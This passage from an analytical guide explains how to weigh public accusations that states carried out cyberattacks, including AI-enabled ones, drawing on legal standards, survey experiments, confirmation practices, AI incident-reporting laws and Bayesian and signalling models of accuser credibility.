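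In the joint study, Yang argues against what he calls "ill-substantiated" accusations, which blame a state without adequate evidence or sound legal reasoning. His objections apply even if the accusations are true. He thinks they are poor deterrents because they are easy to make, and that they can stir up public anger that leaves leaders less room to compromise. They also create a lasting imbalance, since technically capable states make most of the accusations, repeatedly against the same few rivals. Yang expects a state that is repeatedly accused to become increasingly resentful and eventually lash out.

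Yang would require more evidence for more serious claims. International courts use several standards of proof, from a plausible initial case to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Yang thinks public attributions should normally meet the "clear and convincing" standard, meaning that the claim is substantially more likely to be true than false and there is enough evidence for others to cross-check. He also wants states to bear some responsibility for wrong accusations, even if they did nothing beyond making them.

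The study's chapter on American policy found no public attribution by the US government that later proved wrong or that officials had invented. It argues that leaks, whistleblowers and contradictory reports from private companies discourage officials from misrepresenting what their agencies believe. An accusation can serve some purposes, such as warning possible victims, even if the public never sees the evidence.

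The chapter acknowledges that this record is limited, because confirming that public statements match intelligence assessments would require classified information. It also describes two cases in which the first Trump administration misrepresented intelligence about the 2020 election. Officials denied that Russia was supporting the president's re-election, although analysts had concluded that it was. They also implied that China's criticism of US policy was meant to hurt his chances, although analysts thought otherwise. Neither case involved blaming a state for an attack it hadn't carried out, but both show that officials sometimes distort intelligence findings.

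The American record also doesn't settle Yang's complaint. An accusation can go unrefuted because it is true or because nobody outside the government can test it. Yang proposes a standard that many honest accusers could meet only by exposing their sources. It is most useful for judging what has been published, whichever country published it. The claim that AI attacked the Harbin games falls well short of this standard. Neither the American evidence that QTFY worked for the Chinese state nor the Chinese evidence that the NSA attacked the time centre clearly meets it.

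### How the public judges accusations

Experiments suggest that people judge attributions partly by who is accused and who vouches for the claim. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) reports two survey experiments with Americans. The experiments varied whether politicians, intelligence agencies or independent experts endorsed an attribution, and measured confidence in the claim and support for retaliation.

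Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how threatening Russia was in cyberspace, but they responded similarly when independent observers endorsed an attribution. Both trusted independent experts much more than the intelligence agencies. Democrats seemed to answer strategically when agreeing would have meant endorsing a proposal from then-President Donald Trump. Leal and Musgrave conclude that much of the apparent polarisation is "partisan cheerleading", meaning people give answers that support their side.

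That preference is sensible if the experts are independent and have seen the evidence. An outside expert who has read only the government's press release knows less than the agency. 360's founder didn't work for the police, but that was the only sense in which he was an outside expert.

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, studied how certain people need to be before they support a response. In a discrete-choice experiment, 2,025 American respondents chose between invented scenarios whose details varied. Respondents were less willing to retaliate when the attribution was less certain, but uncertainty reduced their willingness more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. Jardine and colleagues conclude that people fill gaps in the evidence with their existing political views about the accused country.

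Support for retaliation is not the same as belief in an accusation, and some of this difference may be reasonable. Someone equally sure that an ally and a rival had each carried out an attack could still prefer to settle the matter quietly with the ally. Both studies also covered only Americans. Still, accusations about AI-enabled attacks often leave out the evidence for the state link, and readers are likely to fill that gap with their existing views.

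Professional observers can also misjudge whether an accusation came with evidence. The Record first reported that China had given no evidence for the attack on its time centre, then corrected the article because CNCERT had published a technical analysis. The error fitted China's reputation for making accusations without technical details, which may be why nobody caught it before publication. Readers would make the opposite mistake if they assumed that a Western company's report contained evidence because such reports usually do.

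Readers can check their judgment by imagining CNCERT's report with the countries swapped, so that an American report accuses a Chinese agency of breaking into the US Naval Observatory because the malware resembled a leaked Chinese tool. If the evidence then seems more convincing, their opinion of the two governments is probably the reason.

A reader can treat accusers equally and still find some more credible from the start. A government has earned more trust if its past accusations have held up, or if its journalists and companies can contradict it without punishment. But the reader should be able to name the reason for the extra trust and apply it to every accuser. For example, "American agencies have a better record on this kind of claim" is a reason others can examine and dispute. "China always says that" is a poor reason to reject a denial, because it applies equally well to true denials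 and false ones.

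## Step six: looking for independent confirmation

An observer who can't fully rely on the accuser or the accused can look for someone else who has checked the claim, but many apparent confirmations only repeat it. In February 2020, after allied governments blamed Russia for cyberattacks on Georgia, the Czech foreign ministry publicly agreed but admitted that it did not have the primary forensic evidence. It saw "no reason to doubt the attribution assessment made by our allies". Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, uses this statement to show that governments sometimes accept an accusation without reviewing the evidence. Such admissions are unusual, so readers more often have to work out for themselves whether a supporter has seen any evidence.

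### Separate data, separate analysts, separate interests

Confirmation is most valuable when it comes from people who used their own data and don't share the accuser's interests. Eichensehr distinguishes *replication*, in which others repeat the analysis using the evidence the accuser provided, from *corroboration*, in which they combine that evidence with their own information. Replication can expose faulty reasoning, but if the original evidence is forged or incomplete, everyone who repeats the analysis may make the same mistake.

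The 2016 intrusion into the Democratic National Committee's network shows the difference. CrowdStrike, which investigated for the committee, blamed Russia in June. By July other security firms, including Fidelis and ThreatConnect, had analysed malware samples and followed up internet addresses that CrowdStrike had provided, and they agreed. These firms competed with CrowdStrike and would have gained attention by proving it wrong, so their agreement was good evidence that it had interpreted the clues correctly. But where they used its samples, they relied on CrowdStrike for what was on the network. The US government, which had its own intelligence, blamed Russia a few weeks before the November election.

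Agreement is worth more from someone who would have preferred a different answer than from an ally or business partner, who may not look very hard for errors. Eichensehr suggests that a Chinese company might help attribute an attack to Russia but not to the Chinese government, and that a former American intelligence official might expose North Korea but not the United States.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two firms working separately each find evidence that is four times as probable if Russia was responsible as if it wasn't. Together, their findings are 16 times as probable if Russia was responsible. If the second firm only read the first firm's report and agreed with it, the figure is still four, even if another ten firms do the same.

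Readers can often tell whether a confirmation is independent by tracing it back to its sources. An independent one usually contains new evidence, such as another victim or a server that the accuser did not mention. In March 2023, German and South Korean agencies issued a joint warning about a hacking group called Kimsuky. The agencies did not blame North Korea themselves. As Rupp and Paulus point out, they said only, in a footnote, that people in the IT security community "regularly link" the group to North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. Anyone who cited the warning as confirmation by two governments would be counting the industry's opinion twice.

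A 2022 advisory by the United States and its partners said that industry reports associated three hacking groups with Russia's FSB, but that the American and British governments had formally attributed only one of them to the agency.

### Which confirmations count for most

The following ranking runs from the most to the least useful for an outsider:

| Confirmation | What it adds | What it often leaves open |
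|---|---|---|
| Evidence tested at a contested trial | Defence lawyers have looked for its faults | Whether a state gave the orders, if the charges don't depend on it |
| A second firm with its own data | Traces from other victims or servers | The state link, if both firms took it from the same older research |
| A victim's forensic report | First-hand evidence of the break-in | Who was responsible, and which AI model they used |
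| An allied government's own assessment | Possibly separate intelligence | How separate it was |
| An allied government's endorsement of a shared assessment | Willingness to take a political risk | Whether it checked the evidence |
| Politicians or news reports citing the accusation | Nothing | Everything |

Which source is most useful depends on which claim is in doubt. A victim's report may be the best evidence that a break-in happened. If one of the organisations that GTG-1002 targeted published its findings, outsiders could learn whether the passwords Claude reported stealing worked, but they would probably learn little about who employed the operators.

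Contested trials come first in the table, but foreign state hackers hardly ever face one. Most of those charged by American prosecutors are outside US custody and never appear in court. A grand jury can indict on probable cause, which the Supreme Court has called "not a high bar". The US Treasury can impose sanctions if it has a reasonable basis for them, and courts usually defer to its judgement. An American official has said that prosecutors bring cybercrime charges only when they could prove them beyond reasonable doubt, but nobody can test that assurance unless the accused appears in court. In 2007 the International Court of Justice said that, as a general rule, it would not give weight to charges in an indictment, because they are one party's allegations.

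Insurance disputes could also bring an attribution before a judge. Eichensehr recounts that insurers refused to pay companies that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars to NotPetya, citing exclusions for war. Both sides have money at stake and a reason to examine the evidence, but a court may be able to interpret the policy without deciding who carried out the attack.

An ally's support is hard to judge because outsiders rarely know what evidence the ally saw. Australia's cyber ambassador told parliament in 2021 that his country and its allies often asked each other to build joint attributions. So when several governments accuse Russia on the same morning, they have usually planned it, and the number that join reflects diplomacy more than evidence. Rupp and Paulus add that some governments cannot verify the intelligence others share with them.

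### How much governments explain

Rupp and Paulus compared 164 official attributions: 109 from the United States, 32 from Germany, 17 from Australia and 6 from Japan. The overall results therefore mainly describe American practice.

All the attributions gave some details of the operation, most often the targets or victims, followed by the dates. Governments said much less about how they had identified the culprit. Germany once referred only to "reliable findings". Australia mentioned advice from its intelligence agencies in a third of its public statements. Almost all the American indictments and sanctions referred to an earlier criminal investigation, so readers can learn who investigated but not necessarily what they found.

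Governments put most of their technical details in advisories for network defenders. Since 2020 the United States had published such an advisory alongside a political statement or an indictment seven times. These advisories make it easier to check how an attack worked, but governments are much less willing to publish the intelligence and political analysis that link the hackers to a state.

Only 25 of the 164 cases involved international coordination. All four countries attributed the same operation only once, in July 2021, when they accused Chinese actors of exploiting Microsoft Exchange email servers. Germany did so through the European Union.

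Governments also varied in how far they supported an accusation. Every attribution statement by Japan's foreign ministry began by referring to another country's accusation, though those of 2018 and 2021 added that Japan had reached the same conclusion itself. When the United States blamed Russia for the SolarWinds intrusions in 2021, the EU expressed solidarity and mentioned the American attribution but made none of its own. All 27 member states have to agree before the EU can issue a joint attribution, but their agreement does not necessarily reflect 27 separate investigations, because some governments may have relied on intelligence from one or two others.

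### What the UN texts ask of accusers

In a 2015 United Nations report, government experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, noted that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". They also wrote that tracing an attack to a country's territory or computers may not be enough to attribute it to that country. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (*The 2015 GGE Report*), negotiators added this passage at the last minute at Russia's request, which was surprising because China had usually been more vocal about evidence. The General Assembly later called on all members to be guided by the UN report.

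The experts did not say to whom a state should substantiate its accusation, so a government could argue that showing its evidence privately to its allies or the accused state is enough. A second United Nations expert report, from 2021, says that a victim state should consider the technical details, the scale and effects of the attack, the wider context and the results of any consultations between the states concerned, and that "substantiated facts" should support this assessment. This guidance, which explains a voluntary norm, describes how a government should reach its conclusion but doesn't tell it to publish anything.

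No state that has published its views on international law in cyberspace accepts a legal duty to disclose the evidence for a public attribution, according to GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a joint study by European and Chinese teams. The study notes Russia's statement that countries "should" refrain from publicly blaming a state "without supplying necessary technical evidence", but doesn't count this as acceptance of a legal duty.

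The American position has moved a little. Rupp and Paulus quote a 2021 statement in which the United States again denied any legal obligation to publish evidence, but said that accusers should, if they can, publish enough "to allow corroboration or cross-checking". Readers can hold later American accusations to that standard. The August 2026 advisory on QTFY met the standard for the group's servers and malware, but not for its claimed work for the Chinese state.

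The two teams in the GCSP study disagreed about how sure a state must be before it retaliates. The European team said that international law sets no particular standard of evidence outside courts, and that a state acts at its own risk, because retaliating against the wrong country may itself be unlawful. The Chinese team said the evidence must reach some threshold, though it was unsure whether anyone could define it. A state that names the wrong culprit but takes no further action may not have broken international law, and mainly risks its reputation.

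The teams also disagreed about evidence that a government obtained illegally, for example by breaking into foreign networks. The Chinese team would not allow a public attribution to be based on it. The European team thought a state could rely on it but would have to answer separately for how it got it. American access to North Korean networks reportedly helped identify the Sony hackers. Under the Chinese team's rule, the United States might have had to withhold a correct attribution if it had obtained that access unlawfully.

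UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) describes how a UN working group that met from 2021 to 2025 created a directory of official contacts and agreed on a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The directory could make private consultation easier. The Global Mechanism could take up the 2021 experts' suggestion that the UN try to foster a common understanding of attribution, but the governments involved have disagreed about evidence for more than a decade.

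### The case for a legal duty to show evidence

Eichensehr wants international law to require any state that publicly blames another for a cyberattack to provide enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. She compares the amount needed to the "preponderance" standard in American civil cases, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. The duty would apply even if the accuser planned no retaliation, and more serious responses would need stronger evidence.

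She illustrates the danger of the present system with an invented case. A major city's power grid fails, and State A immediately blames State B without giving evidence. The accusation is false, but State B can't refute it because there is nothing to examine. State A then argues that countries evidently treat power grids as legitimate targets, and attacks one itself. Customary international law develops partly from what states do, so false beliefs about what they have done can distort it.

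Governments' most obvious objection is that publishing evidence would expose their sources. Eichensehr accepts that some accusations would have to stay private, but she points out that security firms have published detailed attributions without secret intelligence, and that governments could use such work instead of revealing their own intelligence. This reply works better for technical evidence than for evidence linking the attack to a state, since there may be no public substitute for an intercepted order.

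A legal duty might also reduce the number of accusations. Eichensehr considers this an advantage if the accusations it prevents are poorly supported. But it would also prevent some true ones, and possible victims might lose a useful warning. Her rule would still allow governments to publish technical warnings that don't name a state. They could also charge an individual hacker without accusing a state.

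The rule would be hardest on countries with little technical capacity, which might know that someone had attacked them but be unable to prove who did it. Eichensehr thinks an international body could help them investigate.

International law doesn't directly bind companies, but she urges them to meet the same standard voluntarily. AI companies could do so for claims about malware and servers, but it would be much harder for claims about what a model did, because the prompts are in the company's own records and may contain customers' private information or methods that other attackers could copy. Anthropic's public evidence on GTG-1002 would not have met the standard.

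### Proposals for an attribution body

Several groups have proposed an international organisation to investigate attacks and name those responsible. After China dismissed American suspicions over the 2015 theft of government personnel records as neither "responsible nor scientific", *Cyber Attrition* asked what responsible and scientific attribution would look like, and whether a new institution could be credible across borders. The main proposals differ over whether governments should take part:

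| Proposal | Members | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | States | The accused could present a defence, and the council could award damages |
| Microsoft, 2016 | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Technical reports open to peer review, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| RAND, 2017 | Technical and policy experts, but no state representatives | A standing consortium that investigates major attacks |
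| Internet Governance Project, 2018 | A neutral transnational institution | Authoritative public attributions |

*Stateless Attribution*, the RAND proposal by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, has had the most attention. Microsoft paid for the study. Davis and colleagues wanted to exclude governments from the proposed consortium because governments often refuse to disclose evidence, might try to influence the findings, and could steer the consortium away from their own operations. The Internet Governance Project, in *A Global Cyber-Attribution Organization* (2017), compared this with the reasons for keeping internet management independent of states. It also quoted the study's view that members must come from across geopolitical lines.

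The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars that includes Milton Mueller, later made its own proposal. Its 2018 paper *Is It Time to Institutionalize Cyber Attribution* observed that nobody had a systematic plan for testing such ideas and then adopting or dropping them. Baksh (2019), in *Scholars lead push on developing independent, transnational centers to 'vet' cyber-attack attributions*, reported that academics were developing a form of peer review for attributions.

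None of these efforts seems to have produced a body that regularly and publicly names the states behind attacks. The CyberPeace Institute, founded in 2019, helps civilian victims and investigates attacks, but said at its launch that it did not plan to attribute them to states.

Access to evidence is probably the greatest obstacle. Governments may interfere if they join, but without them the organisation may lack the intelligence it needs, and Davis and colleagues conceded that it would be poorly equipped for some cases. International nuclear inspectors can visit declared sites because states have agreed to let them in, but no treaty would give an attribution body access to a ministry's computers or a company's logs.

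A joint organisation would also have difficulty attracting members. Eichensehr doubts that China would join, since its officials have often said attribution is nearly impossible, and without China and its partners much of the world might not believe the findings. Security firms also have little incentive to share their best discoveries with the organisation, because they get valuable publicity from announcing them.

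Eichensehr would welcome such a body as an addition to the current mix of governments, companies and researchers, but not as a replacement. One reason she gives is speed. CrowdStrike blamed Russia for the Democratic National Committee intrusion almost five months before the 2016 election, and an organisation that needed agreement from all its members might not have finished in time. Different audiences also trust different accusers, so several findings may persuade more people than one official verdict, but only if those findings are really separate.

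### What exists for AI-enabled attacks

Laws on AI incidents provide little independent confirmation, because they are meant to inform officials about serious harm. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a spy's theft of confidential files might not qualify.

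A separate EU directive on network security, NIS2, covers many of the organisations that attackers target. A victim must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and say whether it suspects a malicious act, but it doesn't have to say who it thinks was responsible.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Misuse by outsiders counts mainly when it leads to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Most espionage would fall far short of that. The developer must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies and describe it briefly.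 The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, so an outsider can't request one to check a company's public account.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. None of these laws requires an AI company to name a perpetrator, or to show evidence if it publicly names one.

Companies also share information voluntarily. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing helps them find attackers who move from one model to another, but it can make later agreement between them weaker evidence, as with the posts that OpenAI and Microsoft published together in February 2024. Readers could better judge such cases if each company said which leads it received and which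 it found itself.

Outside evaluators might eventually provide a better check. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto them. The next month, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

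These evaluators could check attributions, but none seems to have published a check of an accusation against a foreign state. The companies gave them access to assess models and safety measures. With suitable permission, they could compare a company's public report with its records to confirm that the reported accounts existed, recalculate AI's share of the work, or look for contrary evidence that the company left out. They would need to work with experts who study hacking groups and protect the privacy of innocent users.

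Even then, evaluators could confirm the state link only if the company held the evidence for it. An evaluator at Anthropic could check whether the company's records on GTG-20006 matched Microsoft's description of the hackers, but would have to take the group's link to Russian intelligence on trust, like everyone else.

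## Step seven: working out how far to believe the claim

By this stage an observer may have a specific claim, some evidence for it, an idea of what the accuser wants, a denial and perhaps a confirmation. The observer now has to combine these into a single degree of belief. Economists have long studied the similar problem of how far a listener should believe a speaker who knows more and has an interest in the answer. In their models, much depends on whether the speaker offers only words, gives something up by speaking, or produces evidence that others can check.

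### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. It can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains this with an invented worker, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

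Most accusers are somewhere in between. They would rather not blame the wrong state, but would like the public to think their case is somewhat stronger than it is. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in such situations exact statements stop being believable, but vague ones can still carry some information, and they carry more when the accuser's and the public's interests are closer.

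In an invented example, an AI company's evidence against a state is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 100, and the company always wants readers to think the evidence is 10 points stronger than it is. If the company published the strength as an exact score, it would add 10 points. Once readers learned to subtract 10, the company would add 20, and eventually the scores would mean nothing.

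The company could instead use two phrases, "suspected" for evidence of strength below 30 and "high confidence" for the rest. Readers who understand this take the phrases to mean about 15 and about 65, the middle of each range. With evidence of strength 20, the company wants readers to believe 30. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to exaggerate and writes "suspected". The dividing line falls at 30 because, with evidence of that strength, the company wants readers to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65.

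"High confidence" covers everything from fairly weak evidence to near-proof. A third phrase would not help, because the company would sometimes gain by misusing it. If the company wanted readers to be wrong by 25 points or more, even two phrases would not work.

Anonymous leaks and denials without evidence are weak evidence on their own, because the people making them face almost no penalty if they are wrong. The same is true of "high confidence" when it comes from a company that has published no standard for the phrase and faces no penalty for misusing it. The phrase deserves more weight when it comes from an agency that disciplines analysts for ignoring its definitions, because those analysts have a reason to use it carefully.

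Farrell and Rabin think it would be absurd to treat cheap talk as noise when people share a language and some interests, even though doing so is always logically consistent. In their view, people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

### Costs that show the accuser believes it

A costly signal is one that people would not find worth sending unless they believed what it conveys. In an example from the 1970s by the economist Michael Spence, able workers get more education than less able workers would be willing to get, so employers can treat education as a sign of ability.

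*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applies the idea to governments. Leaders can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. They can also *tie their hands* by making a public commitment that will lose them support at home if they break it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds. *Installment costs* are fixed costs that come later, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country. Leaders bear *reducible costs* at the start, but can recover some of them by carrying out the threat or promise.

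An attribution can involve several of these costs. A government that publishes an intercepted message incurs a sunk cost, because it will probably lose the source. Sanctions that hurt its own exporters for years are an instalment cost. An indictment ties prosecutors' hands, because they will have to prove the charges if the defendant ever appears in court. Putting a reputation at risk works similarly, because the accuser suffers only if it is wrong and someone finds out.

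The last two penalties can be very small. If a hacker in Nanjing has a one-in-a-hundred chance of standing trial, prosecutors with a weak case face a hundredth of the expected embarrassment they would face with a defendant in custody. An accuser's reputation is also fairly safe if nobody can test the claim. A company therefore risks more by publishing a server's address, which other firms can check, than by describing a ministry's intentions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies situations like this, in which a speaker can lie but is penalized for it.

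Small costs may not persuade people. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiments measured what people found credible, which may differ from what they ought to believe. Quek also describes earlier research on costly signals as mixed.

Accepting a loss to make an accusation shows at most that the accuser is sincere. For example, a government that gives up a valuable source to accuse another state almost certainly believes its accusation, but a forged clue may have fooled its analysts.

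### Evidence that others can check

Published indicators, malware samples and copies of passports fit another family of models, in which speakers can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing about the number or say "at least six", but any statement must be true.

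Buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" to get a better price. For the same reason, they should assume that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. A seller who expects this does best by giving the true number. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

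It would often be a mistake to apply this to attributions and assume that any evidence the accuser hasn't published doesn't exist. Milgrom's result requires that the salesman loses nothing by disclosing what he knows and that the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. A government can lose a source by publishing intelligence, and outsiders seldom know what intelligence it has. If it doesn't mention an intercepted phone call, that is very weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

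Extreme scepticism makes more sense for details that a claimant withholds but could publish with little harm. In the GTG-1002 case, for example, Anthropic did not name the Chinese holiday it cited as a clue. Doing so would probably reveal little about its methods, so readers can reasonably give the clue almost no weight until the company names it.

People tend to be less sceptical of silence than they should be in theory. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports experiments in which one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another player, who had to guess it. The guesser earned more for a more accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a higher one. In theory, anyone with a 5 shows it, so silence means 4 at most. Anyone with a 4 then shows it too, and so on until silence can only mean 1.

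The players showed nearly all the highest numbers but often hid middling ones. This helped the players because the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. Guessers improved much faster when they learned the true number right after each round than when they got only aggregate results. Readers of attributions rarely get feedback that quickly.

Grossman also considers qualities that a buyer can't check even after the sale, such as how well a car was built. The seller can still offer a warranty against breakdowns, because anyone can see when a car breaks down. An accuser could similarly predict, for example, that other security firms will find the same malware on networks the accuser has never seen. If they look and find nothing, the accusation becomes less believable.

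### Two accusers and one press release

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 25% chance is odds of one third. The rule is:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one. Odds of 4, for instance, are 4/5, or 80%.

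The following invented figures describe what investigators find after an attack, depending on whether state X was responsible:

| Evidence | If X did it | If X did not |
|---|---|---|
| Looks clear against X | 60% | 5% |
| Is ambiguous | 35% | 45% |
| Doesn't point to X | 5% | 50% |

Evidence sometimes looks clear against an innocent state because of coincidences, errors and false flags.

A cautious accuser names X only when the evidence looks clear. It names X in 60% of cases where X is guilty and 5% where X is innocent, so its accusation has a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12. An eager accuser also names X whenever the evidence is ambiguous. It names X in 95% of cases where X is guilty and 50% where X is innocent, so its accusation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9.

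If X carried out 100 of 200 attacks, the cautious accuser names X 65 times and is right 60 times (92%). The eager accuser names X 145 times and is right 95 times (66%). Both may publish the same press release, so readers have to judge which kind of accuser wrote it.

The result also depends on what readers believed before the accusation:

| Belief before | After the cautious accuser names X | After the eager accuser names X |
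|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 39% |
| 50% | 92% | 66% |

A reader who started at 25% should still think X is probably innocent after hearing the eager accuser.

The eager accuser can accuse X without inventing anything, by truthfully writing that ambiguous evidence is "consistent with" X. But in this example such evidence is slightly more common when X is innocent, with a ratio of 35/45, or about 0.8. A reader who saw the evidence itself would lower the probability that X was responsible from 50% to 44%.

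Readers often won't know which kind of accuser they are dealing with. If both kinds seem equally likely, the correct ratio is 2.8, which moves even odds to 74%. A simple average of 12 and 1.9 gives about 7, which is too high. The eager accuser makes ten times as many false accusations, so its ratio should count ten times as much.

A costly signal helps by making it more likely that the accuser is the cautious kind. But only better evidence can raise the ratio above 12, because even a perfectly honest accuser will sometimes find convincing evidence against an innocent state.

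The starting belief should reflect what the reader knew before the accusation, such as which states had a motive and the ability to attack. Readers should not count a fact twice. Someone who starts out strongly suspecting Russia because the victims were Ukrainian can't then treat the choice of Ukrainian victims as further evidence. Two careful readers who agree about everything the accuser published may still reach different conclusions because they started from different beliefs.

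### Adding a confirmation

The ratios of independent findings multiply, as in step six. If a second firm's finding is four times as likely when X is guilty as when X is innocent, the eager accuser's ratio of 1.9 rises to 7.6. Starting from even odds, the probability that X is guilty is then 88%, instead of 66% with the accuser's claim alone. A routine denial by X, with its ratio of 0.98 from step five, leaves the result at 88%.

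A news report that merely repeats the accusation has a ratio of 1, so it should leave belief in the claim unchanged. Milgrom calls this neutral news. A reader who mistook just three unchecked reports for separate findings, each with a ratio of 1.9, would raise their belief in the eager accuser's claim from 66% to 93%, which is slightly higher than the cautious accuser's claim deserves.

The ratios can be multiplied only if the two sources would make unrelated mistakes. A second firm with data from its own customers may still be misled by the same false flag as the first. The ratio for its finding would then be between 1 and 4, and outsiders could only guess the exact value.

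### Leaving cases out and stretching weak ones

Accusers can distort the record in their own interest by choosing which sound findings to publish, or by shading, which means presenting ambiguous evidence as if it were clear.

If the cautious accuser publishes only half its findings against X, choosing them for reasons unrelated to whether X is guilty, it accuses X in 30% of the guilty cases and 2.5% of the innocent ones. The ratio is still 12, so each published accusation is as believable as before.

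Selective publication can make the total number of findings against each state misleading. An accuser might have equally clear evidence of 20 attacks by X and 20 by an ally, but publish 18 of the first group and two of the second. All 20 published findings could be correct, yet a reader who counted them would think X was nine times as active as the ally. The commercial security reports in step four distort the overall picture in this way.

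A misleading total can also affect how people judge the next case. A reader who has seen 18 reports about X and two about its ally may start out 50% suspicious of X when 25% would be fairer. If the eager accuser then names X, the reader's suspicion rises to 66% instead of 39%.

Selective publication also makes silence less informative. If the cautious accuser is known to have investigated an attack and always publishes clear findings, its silence should lower suspicion of X from 50% to 30%. If it publishes only half of them, suspicion should fall only to 42%.

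Shading weakens every accusation, including those based on excellent evidence, because readers can't tell which ones they are. A little shading does a lot of damage:

| Share of ambiguous cases in which the accuser names X | Likelihood ratio | Belief after starting at 50% | Belief after starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 92% | 80% |
| One in ten | 6.7 | 87% | 69% |
| One in five | 4.8 | 83% | 61% |
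| Half | 2.8 | 74% | 48% |
| All | 1.9 | 66% | 39% |

Stretching the evidence in just one ambiguous case in ten cuts the ratio almost in half. Stretching also makes an accuser's silence more informative. If an accuser who would name X on the slightest evidence investigates and doesn't name X, a 50% suspicion of X should fall to 9%.

Choosing evidence within a single case is much closer to shading than to selective publication. Investigators might have ten unrelated clues, each with a 60% chance of pointing to X if X is guilty and a 20% chance if X is innocent. If a clue picked at random points to X, its ratio is 3. But even if X is innocent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten points to it. If the accuser looks through all ten and publishes only one that fits, the ratio falls to about 1.1, even if the published clue is accurate. This is a good reason to ask what else the investigators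 found and whether any of it pointed elsewhere.

### The blame game

A victim may know who attacked it and choose to say nothing. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) model this choice as a game between an attacker and a victim in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*.

The attacker decides whether to attack. If it does, the victim decides whether to blame it publicly. An attacker is *vulnerable* if blame would hurt it, perhaps because it is in a weak diplomatic position or open to a counterattack. The attacker knows whether it is vulnerable, and so does a *knowledgeable* victim. A victim who is not knowledgeable either can't attribute the attack convincingly or can't tell whether blame would hurt, and has to rely on an estimate, *v*, of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. The attacker has to guess whether the victim is knowledgeable.

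Apart from the damage done by the attack, the victim's payoffs are:

| Victim's choice | Attacker is vulnerable | Attacker is not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Gains *g* | Loses *c* if knowledgeable, *C* if not |
| Stay silent | Loses *N* if knowledgeable, *n* if not | Loses *N* if knowledgeable, *n* if not |

The harm from staying silent includes public anger. It is at least as great for a knowledgeable victim as for one with little evidence, because the public expects a knowledgeable victim to act. The harm from blaming an invulnerable attacker includes looking powerless or provoking retaliation. This harm is at least as great for a victim with little evidence, so *C* is never less than *c*.

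A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if silence would cost more, that is, if *N* is greater than *c*. For a victim who is not knowledgeable, blaming has an expected payoff of *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C*, while silence gives −*n*. Blaming is therefore better when

*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

The paper's conclusion prints a different formula, but this is the one that follows from the payoffs.

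With invented values of 4 for *g*, 6 for *C* and 1 for *n*, the victim should blame the attacker if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that blame will hurt the attacker. If public anger raises *n* to 4, the threshold falls to 20%, so accusing someone can become the better choice even though the victim has learned nothing new about the attack. When a government names a culprit after months of silence, readers should therefore check whether it has new evidence or is only under new pressure.

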